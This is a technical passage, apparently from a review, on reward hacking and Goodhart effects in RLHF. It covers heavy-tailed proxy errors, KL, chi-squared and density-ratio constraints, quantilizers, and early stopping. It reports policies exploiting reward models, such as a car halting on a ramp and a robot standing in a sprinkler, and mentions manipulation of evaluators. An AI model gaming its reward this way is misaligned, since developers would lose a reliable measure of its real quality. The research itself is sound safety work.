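They suggest, as a rough limit on selection, keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between U and V on ordinary outputs. That means keeping at least about half of the candidates when ρ is 0.9, and at least the top 14% when ρ is 0.99. But this limit is too strict as a general rule. In one of their examples, where V and X both follow power laws, the formula would put the limit near one in 256, but the harm starts only when selection keeps about one output in four million.

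For a log-normal error, their numerical calculations show V rising, falling and then rising to a new high. They could not analyse this case theoretically, but Theorem 5 applies because a log-normal error is subexponential and their V is bounded. The second rise therefore cannot last.

Best-of-N sampling is less exposed to heavy-tailed errors than a general policy with the same KL divergence, because it can make an output at most N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N for a broad class of heavy tails. The t^−3 power law is too heavy for the theorem, but even with that tail, taking the best of 16 raises the mean error by only 1.9, with a KL divergence of up to 1.84 nats.

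### When bad outputs have the largest errors

With independent errors, strong selection brings V back to where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors depend on V, V can fall without limit, even if the proxy is unbiased and equally noisy at every level of true value. In their example, V is never positive, and −V follows an exponential distribution. The error has mean zero and the same variance at each value of V, but its tail gets slightly heavier as V falls. The chance of an error above x falls as x^−4 where V is zero and almost as slowly as x^−3 where V is very negative. As the selection threshold rises, this small difference in exponents eventually outweighs everything else, and the selected outputs come from ever lower values of V. Checking the proxy's average error and variance at each value of V would not reveal the problem.

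Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V falls to its minimum of zero. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law, but large errors occur mostly where V is small. With the t^−3 tail, average V among outputs that score above 100 is about one millionth. V falls faster if the error's tail is lighter, because in the coupling they chose, the average V of outputs with errors above x equals the probability of such an error, so rarer errors come with lower V.

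A small KL budget limits the harm to V in both examples, because V is light-tailed, but a higher U no longer implies a higher V. Keeping only the outputs that score above 100 in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example uses 13.8 nats. A policy with a budget of 0.0003 nats could instead move 0.001% of its probability to outputs with errors above a million, which would raise U by 15 and lower V by 0.00001.

### Would training find these policies?

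The theorems show that bad policies exist within any budget, but not that training leads to them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the low-KL policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think it more likely that U and the KL divergence will both grow during training, which might let V grow too.

Sampling is one obstacle, because reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the model has produced. In the power-law example, an error above a million has a probability of 10^−18 under the reference, so no training run would sample one by chance. Ten million samples would contain about one error above 200. A policy that relied on errors above 200 would need to produce them 5% of the time to raise the mean by 15, which implies a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. That is 2,000 times the divergence in the table's last row, though the gain is still 14 times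 what a sub-Gaussian error of scale 1 would allow. This calculation probably understates what training can do, since a policy that has moved towards moderately large errors will sample responses near them, and some of those may have larger errors still.

Developers could also notice the problem, because a reward this rare has to be large to affect the average, and a reward of 300 among rewards near 1.5 stands out in any log. This safeguard depends on someone looking at the rewards, and would fail if a future training method made them hard to inspect.

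Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect V to stay near its reference level when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. They imagine a system that can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large the error is when it does. Suppose that 1% of responses already have errors above 1,000. Increasing the KL divergence by 0.01 nats to make those errors larger raises the threshold to about 1,400 and the average score by 6. If V is normal with variance 1, using the same 0.01 nats to improve quality could raise the average score by at most 0.14. With the KL divergence fixed, training that follows the steepest gain in U would therefore reduce quality to allow larger errors.

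Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores that they had made heavy-tailed. They raised the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. They scored the results with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for the true value and was not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold score rose and then collapsed.

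So heavy-tailed rewards can do harm in real training, but not quite in the way Corollary 1 describes. The policy in the experiment moved well away from the reference and the gold score fell, which is the familiar kind of overoptimisation, whereas in the corollary the policy hardly leaves the reference and V stays the same.

### Bounded rewards and clipping

A language model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many texts, so its reward model has a highest possible score. Strictly speaking, then, no real reward model has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues still treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

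How much this matters depends on the highest score. If the power law stops at an error of 1,000, a gain of 15 costs at least about a quarter of a nat, and no policy can get it for less. The sub-Gaussian bound now holds as well, but with a scale of up to half the range, or about 500. At a quarter of a nat, it allows a rise of some 350. The guarantee is valid and practically useless. (How heavy the tails of actual reward models are is a question for measurement.)

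Developers can also impose a much lower ceiling by clipping the reward, replacing any score outside fixed limits with the nearest limit. If the clipped reward lies between −1 and 1, exponential tilting multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^(2/β). This factor is about 7 at β = 1, so a response with a probability of 10^−18 remains negligible. At β = 0.1 it is about 485 million, so developers still need a reasonably strong penalty alongside clipping.

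The limit has to apply to each response's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracting a KL penalty. A few enormous scores would bring the function close to its ceiling while adding almost no KL divergence. After that, the best way to improve the objective would be to reduce the KL divergence, which would return V to its reference level.

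Clipping also misstates any goal whose true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Suppose a trade earns 1 with a probability of 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise, for an average loss of about 9. If the reward cannot go below −10, the trade appears to earn 0.89 on average, and the agent will learn to make it. Clipping has removed the heavy tail from the proxy, but the proxy is now wrong by 990 on each losing trade.

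Bounding the reward may do little harm in language models, where the reward is only a stand-in for what we want. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming rewards when training a two-billion-parameter model. The best one subtracted the score of a reference response and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, an AI judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model about 71% of the time, after an adjustment for length. For a model trained on the raw reward, the figure was 0.1%.

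Simple clipping of the reward to within one standard deviation of the mean did no better than the raw reward, at 0%. This may be because the mean was a running mean, so the ceiling could rise with the policy's scores. The result also fits the analysis of light-tailed errors, in which V can fall a long way when the errors depend on V. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the sense of Corollary 1, but not ordinary overoptimisation.

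### Whether errors have heavier tails than values

If the true value V and the error X are independent and both heavy-tailed, the result of strong selection depends on which has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation between V and the proxy U among the top outputs goes to one, so the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger. If X has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative.

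In an online exchange about Kwa and colleagues' theorems, one participant expected V and X to have similarly heavy tails. The theory would then predict almost nothing, so the participant asked why errors should have the heavier tail. The respondent gave two reasons. Goodhart's law is very common in practice, and most measures work only because people notice and fix their failures. Reward hacking in reinforcement learning also often produces extremely high scores. The respondent conceded that errors might be smaller than true values if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it with new data.

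Neither reason is conclusive, because both suggest that errors can be very large but give little evidence about how large true values can be. Reports of reward hacking are also a skewed sample, since people are more likely to write about a score thousands of times too high than about a slight overestimate. True value clearly has a heavy tail when it is measured in trading profits, but it is much harder to think of a chatbot answer a million times better than a typical good one, so in that case the error can probably be more extreme than the true value.

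A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* instead questions the assumption that X and V are independent. An expert can normally form a sound opinion of a research proposal by reading it, but might not if the proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The resulting error would be nothing like independent noise. This is a good objection to Theorem 5 as a model of real optimisation, but it does not affect Theorems 1 and 3 or Corollary 1, which do not assume independence.

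Dependence can also help the designer. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* accepts that ambitious plans are probably harder to evaluate, which would give them larger errors, but notes that some excellent proposals may be unusually easy to check. For example, a computer can efficiently verify a formal mathematical proof, however hard the proof was to find.

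## Constraints stricter than KL and what they guarantee

A limit on KL divergence fails against heavy-tailed errors because it depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows far more slowly than the errors. Stricter constraints use a penalty that rises faster with the ratio.

### From a logarithm to a hard cap

As before, let w be the density ratio P(x)/Q(x). KL divergence averages log w under the new policy, while chi-squared divergence uses w itself:

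χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[w] − 1 = E_Q[(w − 1)²]

The second form is the variance of w under the reference. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, here greater than 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_P[w^(α−1)]

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises. It approaches KL as α goes to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. The strictest constraint caps the density ratio w at N for every output.

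The table applies these measures to the power-law policies of the previous section, each of which raises the mean error by about 15.

| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 1.2 (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 3.2 | 10,000 | 10^5 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 100,000 | 10^7 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 million | 10^9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 100 million | 10^13 |

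As the errors become rarer and larger, the KL divergence goes to zero but chi-squared grows in proportion to t. A chi-squared budget of 1,000 would exclude all four policies. Rényi divergence of order 1.2 also shrinks, as KL does, so a Rényi budget helps only if the order is high enough. Some other common measures are even weaker than KL here. For example, total variation distance, the total probability that moves, is only 0.00001 for the last policy.

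### Which errors each constraint can limit

Hölder's inequality gives the order needed. Since E_P[|X|] = E_Q[w·|X|],

E_P[|X|] ≤ (E_Q[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_Q[|X|^k])^(1/k), where k = α/(α − 1)

The first factor depends only on the Rényi divergence and the second only on the error under the reference. A budget of order α therefore limits the mean error whenever the average of |X|^k is finite. For chi-squared, k is 2, so the error needs a finite variance. Subtracting the means first gives a sharper version, where σ_X is the standard deviation of X under the reference:

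|E_P[X] − E_Q[X]| ≤ σ_X · √χ²

A hard cap needs only a finite mean.

If the chance of an error above t falls as t^−a, where a is the tail index, the average of |X|^k is finite only when k is less than a. The errors in the table have a tail index of 3, which requires an order above 1.5, so order 1.2 is too low. A tail index of 1.5 requires an order above 3, so chi-squared is too weak. For example, a policy could raise the chance of an error above 100 million from 10^−12 to 10^−7, which would add 30 to the mean error with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01.

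With a tail index of 3, the error has a variance of 0.75, so by the inequality, raising its mean by 15 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The smallest divergence that any policy can achieve this with is about 660. Under a hard cap on the density ratio, the cap must be at least 1,331 to allow the same rise. Both constraints therefore limit the rise, whereas any KL budget allows all of it.

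### Capping the density ratio

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a method with a hard cap on the density ratio. It ranks outputs by U and samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. The density ratio is 1/q for the outputs it keeps and zero for the rest.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the reference is the behaviour of human traders, and one in a million of their strategies would cause a crash. A quantilizer with q = 1% then chooses such a strategy at most once in 10,000 times. The same holds for any cost c that is never negative:

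E_P[c] = E_Q[w·c] ≤ E_Q[c]/q

The designer only has to know that 1/q times the cost of the reference behaviour would be acceptable. They do not have to know what the cost is or measure it during optimisation.

Taylor also proved that no policy with the same cap has a higher average U than a quantilizer. To maximise average U under a cap, we give the outputs with the highest U as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until all the probability is assigned, and the result is a quantilizer. The online essay *when to use quantilization* points out that the best guarantee on V therefore also comes from quantilizing, with a suitable q.

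For example, let U be normal with standard deviation 1 under the reference, and let V be U minus a hidden cost that averages 0.05. Sampling from the top 10% raises average U by 1.76 and could raise the average cost to 0.5, so average V is at least 1.26, about the best guarantee any cutoff gives. Sampling from the top 1% raises average U by 2.67, but the average cost could reach 5, and the guarantee falls to −2.3.

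The argument assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If actions can also do great hidden good, the good and the harm may nearly cancel under the reference. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so the guaranteed bound has to be 1/q times the harm alone. A designer may then have no safe choice except q = 1, which means imitating the reference.

Best-of-N sampling has a density ratio of at most N, so, like a quantilizer with the same cap, it can multiply expected harm by at most N, provided harm is never negative. With normally distributed scores and a cap of 16, best-of-16 raises average U by 1.77 standard deviations, and a quantilizer raises it by 1.97. But best-of-16 stays closer to the reference on average, with a chi-squared divergence of at most 7.3, compared with 15 for the quantilizer.

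### The optimum under a Rényi budget

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi budget of order α. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the top-scoring outputs, it is

P*(x) ∝ Q(x) · max(U(x) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

where the budget determines the threshold t. Outputs that score below t get no probability. Above t, the density ratio grows as a power of the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At α = 2, which is the chi-squared case, it grows linearly. As α goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero, every output above the threshold gets the same ratio, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

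When errors are small, the choice of constraint matters much less. In the three-output example from the first section, the best penalty strength gives an average V of 0.862 with KL and 0.878 with chi-squared, and the best hard cap gives 0.880, compared with 0.74 for the reference.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far U can rise. Their theorem covers scores for which the chance of a deviation above x falls roughly as e^(−(x/C)^θ). If θ is below 1 the tail is heavy, but every moment is still finite, so any order above 1 is enough. The limit is

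E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where c depends only on α and θ. The theorem shows that a fixed Rényi budget rules out unlimited growth in the proxy, but the limit is loose for small budgets. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2 it is at least 8.9C even at zero divergence, where the policy has not changed at all. The chi-squared inequality does better there because its limit goes to zero with the budget. For scores with a tail of e^(−√x), which have a variance of 20, a chi-squared budget of 1 limits the rise to 4.5.

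None of these limits on U shows that V improves. They exclude catastrophic Goodhart, but a policy could spend its whole budget on moderately overrated outputs and leave V lower than before. (In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues did find that higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores in closer agreement than KL did.)

### From correlation to a gain in true value

To guarantee a gain in V, we need an assumption about how V relates to U. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that U and V have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower V than the reference policy.

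Let u and v be U and V after subtracting their reference means and dividing by their reference standard deviations. We can then write u = r·v + e, where e has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference. Averaging under the new policy gives E_P[u] = r·E_P[v] + E_P[e]. By the chi-squared inequality, E_P[e] is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and therefore

E_P[v] ≥ (1/r) · (E_P[u] − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

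This suggests training to maximize the average of U minus √χ² times σ_U√(1 − r²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of U under the reference. A better proxy has a higher r, which makes √(1 − r²) smaller, so it needs a weaker penalty.

Suppose r = 0.5 and the chi-squared budget is 0.25. The linear reweighting w = 1 + 0.5u uses the whole budget and raises U by 0.5 standard deviations. V rises by the covariance of v and w, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 standard deviations. This holds for any joint distribution with that correlation, even one in which the highest-scoring outputs are terrible, because linear reweighting gives those outputs too little weight to cancel the gain.

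The formula above guarantees a rise of only 0.13 in this example. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* improves it by starting from v instead, as r·u plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with u. The part of w that varies linearly with u cannot move this remainder, and it accounts for (E_P[u])² of the chi-squared divergence. Only the rest can do harm:

E_P[v] ≥ r · E_P[u] − √((1 − r²) · (χ² − (E_P[u])²))

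With linear reweighting the last term is zero, and the bound gives the full 0.25.

Larger budgets weaken the guarantee. A density ratio cannot be negative, so w = 1 + 0.5u is possible only if no output scores more than two standard deviations below the mean. At a chi-squared divergence of 4, no output could score more than half a standard deviation below the mean. If some outputs score below the limit, the best policy stops producing the low-scoring ones, so w is no longer linear in U and the last term grows. Both bounds are positive only if the correlation between w and U exceeds √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 for r = 0.5 and 0.44 for r = 0.9.

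Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy exists that improves both U and V, but no policy makes their bound positive. Optimising the bound in these environments leaves the policy at the reference, so it avoids harm but misses the possible improvement.

The assumption about r is also hard to check with ordinary held-out data, because r is the correlation over the whole reference distribution. If a reward model's mean squared error under that distribution is a fraction ε of the variance of V, r is at least 1 − ε, but a sample can miss rare outputs that contribute much of the variance. In the earlier example, one output in a million has a true value of −1,000 and supplies nearly all of the variance of V. A test on a few thousand outputs would almost certainly miss it and could give a misleading value of r.

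### Why they constrain occupancy measures

Outside single-response language tasks, a policy acts repeatedly and its actions change what happens next. Laidlaw and colleagues apply their chi-squared term to the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual RLHF penalty instead compares the probabilities of actions in each state. A small change in those probabilities can lead to a large change in which states the policy visits.

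One of their proofs uses an environment in which an agent can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return, while the proxy wrongly scores the bad state higher. With a correlation of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and spends 12.5% of its discounted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance of slipping to 2% raises that share to 16.7%.

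The change lowers V by 0.08 standard deviations and raises U by the same amount. The KL divergence between action probabilities averages only 0.0003 nats per step, so even a penalty strength of 100 would not prevent the change. With a discount factor closer to 1 and a correspondingly smaller chance of slipping, this KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the harm remains. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures stays near 0.03.

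Laidlaw and colleagues generalise this to a theorem: no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee that V improves, whichever f-divergence it uses and however it is scaled. (The f-divergences, which include KL and chi-squared, are averages under the reference of some convex function f of the density ratio.)

When a language model writes a single response, the two KL divergences are equal, because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language models act over several turns or use tools.

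They tested the method in five settings:

- **Traffic:** the policy controls some of the cars near a highway on-ramp. The proxy is average speed and V is based on commute time.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated patients. The proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin, and V measures health risk.
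- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid world. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.
- **RLHF:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion is the gold reward model.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

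| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did harm in every setting. In the traffic setting, the controlled car stopped on the ramp and let the highway traffic speed past. The occupancy constraint achieved 86% of the possible improvement in glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic setting, where the reference policy was probably too far from a good one.

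Most of the benefit came from constraining occupancy, and less from replacing KL with chi-squared. In glucose control, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared on occupancy, while a chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8, worse than the reference policy. In the pandemic setting, a KL penalty on the states visited scored best, at −10.24.

In the RLHF setting, where occupancy makes no difference, chi-squared gave a small gain over KL and more consistent results. An AI judge preferred the chi-squared policy to the starting model in 52.8% of comparisons at the median, ranging from 52.0% to 54.0% over five runs. The KL policy had a median of 51.5%, but one run collapsed to 11.9%.

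These results show what the constraints can do when someone chooses the penalty strength by looking at V. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticises this as impossible in practice. The choice matters a great deal. In traffic, the best coefficient for chi-squared on occupancy gave −1.15, and a quarter of that coefficient gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

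*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which doesn't require access to V. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose control. But the real correlation is still unknown, and a worst case computed for r = 0.9 guarantees nothing if the real correlation is 0.5.

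### Chi-squared and the coverage of preference data

In the results so far, the proxy has a fixed error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask how the error depends on the amount of preference data. Chi-squared appears here for a simple reason. A reward model fitted to responses from the reference policy has a small mean squared error on those responses, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality carries this over to another policy P:

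E_P[|X|] ≤ √(C · E_Q[X²]), where C = E_P[w] = 1 + χ²

C is the coverage coefficient. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on reference responses, the average error under a policy with C = 16 is at most 0.4. A bound on KL divergence gives no such guarantee from the mean squared error alone.

Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under exponential tilting, U equals β log w plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so a policy's density ratios imply a reward for each response. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response people preferred.

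Huang and colleagues replace log w with w + log w, which corresponds to a penalty of KL plus half of chi-squared as defined above. They need the KL term because the optimum under chi-squared alone can give some responses zero probability, and a reward cannot then be recovered from the density ratio.

The change greatly reduces the largest density ratios. In the earlier example, with the reward clipped to between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the ratio falls from 485 million under KL to about 18.

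Their main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's average V can fall below that of any other policy. With n preference comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well, including the reference, for which C is 1. For DPO and ordinary RLHF, the known guarantees depend on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, which may be very large. Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO either overoptimises or is far too cautious, whatever the value of β.

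The theorem has large constants and strong assumptions. The bound includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward, so a range of 5 multiplies the bound by about 22,000. To get the √C rate, developers must set β using the coverage of a policy they do not know. They can choose β without this knowledge, but the rate is then proportional to C.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem treats V as the reward that explains people's choices and assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy for V. Under these assumptions, the error X comes only from having too little data. If people reliably prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, more comparisons will not correct the proxy, and the guarantee will hold for the wrong V.

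The same reasoning applies to best-of-N. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), Huang and colleagues also prove, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), that best-of-N overoptimises when N is large and the reward model's error is fixed, and propose a remedy based on chi-squared.

The coverage inequality shows how this can happen. For best-of-N, C is at most N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. With 16 samples, the average error can be up to 2.9 times the root-mean-square error on reference responses, and with 1,000 samples it can be up to 22 times. The expected gain in a normally distributed U rises only from 1.8 to 3.2 standard deviations over the same range. A larger N helps find good responses that the reference rarely produces, but it also allows a larger average error.

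Aminian and colleagues study a softer version that picks one of the N samples at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with U. They find that it reduces overoptimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, treat many such penalties together. For a suitable convex function f, the optimal density ratio is

w = h((U − λ)/β)

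where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, h is an exponential, which gives exponential tilting. The formula requires the derivative of f to be undefined at zero, which is why Huang and colleagues had to add KL to chi-squared.

Wu and colleagues study online training, in which developers keep collecting comparisons on the policy's new responses. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T for every f in this class. They measure the shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty, so the theorem does not show which penalty gives the highest V. But it suggests that developers who can keep collecting data may choose a stricter penalty without learning much more slowly.

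### The price of a stricter constraint

A density ratio measures how unusual an output is, and rare outputs can be excellent. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one of every million attempts, and training could raise its success rate to 50%. The KL divergence would be 6.2 nats, less than that of best-of-2,000 sampling, but the density ratio would be 500,000 and the chi-squared divergence 250,000. A limit of 1,000 on the chi-squared divergence would hold the success rate to about 3%, and a limit of 1,000 on the density ratio would hold it to 0.1%. These figures would be the same if the rare output were an exploit of the reward model instead of a solution.

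The choice of constraint therefore depends on whether the rare, high-scoring outputs are likely to be discoveries or mistakes. If they can be checked reliably, as formal proofs can, a hard cap mostly prevents the model from learning. If the score comes from a reward model that was not trained on such outputs, the cap blocks many more mistakes than discoveries.

Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few huge ratios can dominate the average. The last policy in the first table has a chi-squared divergence of 100 million, all of it from outputs that appear once in 100,000 samples. A developer who drew 10,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them, and would then estimate the divergence as zero. A hard cap built into the sampling procedure, as in best-of-N, avoids this problem.

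In other environments even the individual ratios are unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated them with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference's. To keep training stable, they capped the resulting penalty and discarded the top and bottom 1% of ratios when averaging. Discarding these removes many of the extreme ratios that make chi-squared stricter than KL.

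*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that the discriminator had also received too little training, and that the resulting policies still visited states the reference never reached. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. The paper's own bound on the error in the estimated ratios shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

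## Early stopping in theory and in small simulated environments

A penalty on density ratios works only as well as those ratios are estimated. Early stopping doesn't require estimating them, because it limits distance by capping the number of small training updates.

### Why stopping early limits distance

When a policy produces a single output, we can work out exactly how far it moves. Suppose that training changes the probability of each output in proportion to how far its score is above or below the current average:

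dP_t(x)/dt = P_t(x) · (U(x) − E_P_t[U])

Natural policy gradient, a standard training method, follows this equation when its steps are very small. Dividing by P_t(x) and integrating from time 0, when the policy is the reference Q, gives log(P_t(x)/Q(x)) = t · U(x) minus a term that is the same for every output. Therefore

P_t(x) ∝ Q(x) · e^(t·U(x))

This is the exponentially tilted policy with β = 1/t, so stopping at time t gives the same policy as training to the end under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. In the three-output example, the policy at time 20 matches the table's row for β = 0.05, where V is close to its peak. By time 200 it matches the row for β = 0.005, and V is well below its starting value.

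Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same equivalence for policies that act repeatedly, in problems with finitely many states and actions. Their penalty is the KL divergence between action probabilities, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Müller and Cayci also show that other training dynamics imply other measures of distance. The general idea is much older than RLHF. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) compares stopped gradient descent with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, and traces early stopping to work in applied mathematics from 1974.

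Early stopping acts like a KL penalty on action probabilities, so it has the same weaknesses, including vulnerability to heavy-tailed errors. If an output has a probability of 10^−18 and scores a million more than any other, the equation above makes it as likely as all the others combined by time 0.00004, before anything else has noticeably changed. In real training, sampling gives some protection that the exact theory leaves out, because such an unlikely output would almost never be sampled.

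### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of occupancy measures to derive a rule for when to stop, which the equivalence does not provide. They write a policy's occupancy measure as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. Each pair also has a reward, so the policy's total reward is the sum of occupancy times reward over all pairs.

The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A reward function can be represented as the direction in this shape in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between the directions of U and V measures how good the proxy is, and it is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies in the same order.

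In two dimensions the polytope is a polygon. If U rises fastest towards the east, the optimiser starts somewhere in the middle and heads due east until it reaches an edge. It then follows the edge in whichever direction raises U, turning at each corner, until no direction raises U.

Suppose the first edge turns the path to 50° north of east, the second turns it to 70°, and each leg is one unit long. V points 30° away from U, but the optimiser cannot tell on which side. The table gives the gains on each leg, with U and V scaled so that the best possible gain is 1 per unit of distance.

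| Leg | Direction of travel | Gain in U | Gain in V if V points 30° south of east | Gain in V if V points 30° north of east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Due east | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| First edge | 50° north of east | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Second edge | 70° north of east | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

In the interior, V rises whenever its direction is less than 90° from U's. On the edges, whether V rises depends on which way the path turns. If V points south, the second edge runs 100° away from V's direction, so V falls. If V points north, V rises along the same edge, although the U column is identical in both cases.

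Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in U per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. As optimisation continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of moving against V grows.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a designer knows that the angle between U and V is at most θ. A step at an angle α to the direction of U could be as much as α + θ away from V. If that is more than 90°, some possible V falls. The condition α + θ > 90° is the same as cos α < sin θ, and cos α is something the designer can measure, since it is the gain in U per unit of distance divided by the largest possible gain. This gives the rule in Corollary 1: stop at the first policy i for which

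(J_U(i+1) − J_U(i)) / ‖η(i+1) − η(i)‖ < sin θ · ‖U‖

Here J_U is the total proxy reward, η is the occupancy measure and ‖U‖ is the length of the proxy vector within the polytope, which equals the gain per unit of distance in the interior. At θ = 30°, training stops when the rate of gain falls below half of its initial best. At 10° it can continue until the rate is down to 17%, and at 60° it has to stop at 87%. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, and would return the starting policy.)

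In the table, the rule stops before the second edge, where the rate of gain is 0.34. If V points south, stopping avoids a loss of 0.17. If V points north, stopping forgoes a gain of 0.77, which is 30% of the total the three legs would have produced.

The rule is optimal in a worst-case sense. Every step before the stopping point raises V for every true reward within the angle θ, and the next step would lower it for at least one of them. According to Corollary 1, the policy at this point also has the highest worst-case V of any on the path. This holds in the two-dimensional example if we measure V relative to the starting policy. With more dimensions, the next step may lower V for a reward other than the one with the lowest V so far, so the worst case can sometimes improve a little after the stopping point. The guarantee that V never falls before the stopping point still holds.

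A related result searches all policies, not just those on the optimization path, for the one with the best worst-case reward. Its objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty, scaled by tan θ, on the part of the occupancy measure orthogonal to U. This has the same form as the correlation-based bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, with cos θ in place of the correlation r. However, the correlation-based bound measures distance by weighting each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it, while distance in the polytope weights all pairs equally.

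### Results in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in four kinds of environment: grids with up to 14 squares on a side, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip off, random environments with up to 512 states, and trees. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as V, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing angles from V. They then optimised each proxy at many strengths, starting from a policy that acts at random.

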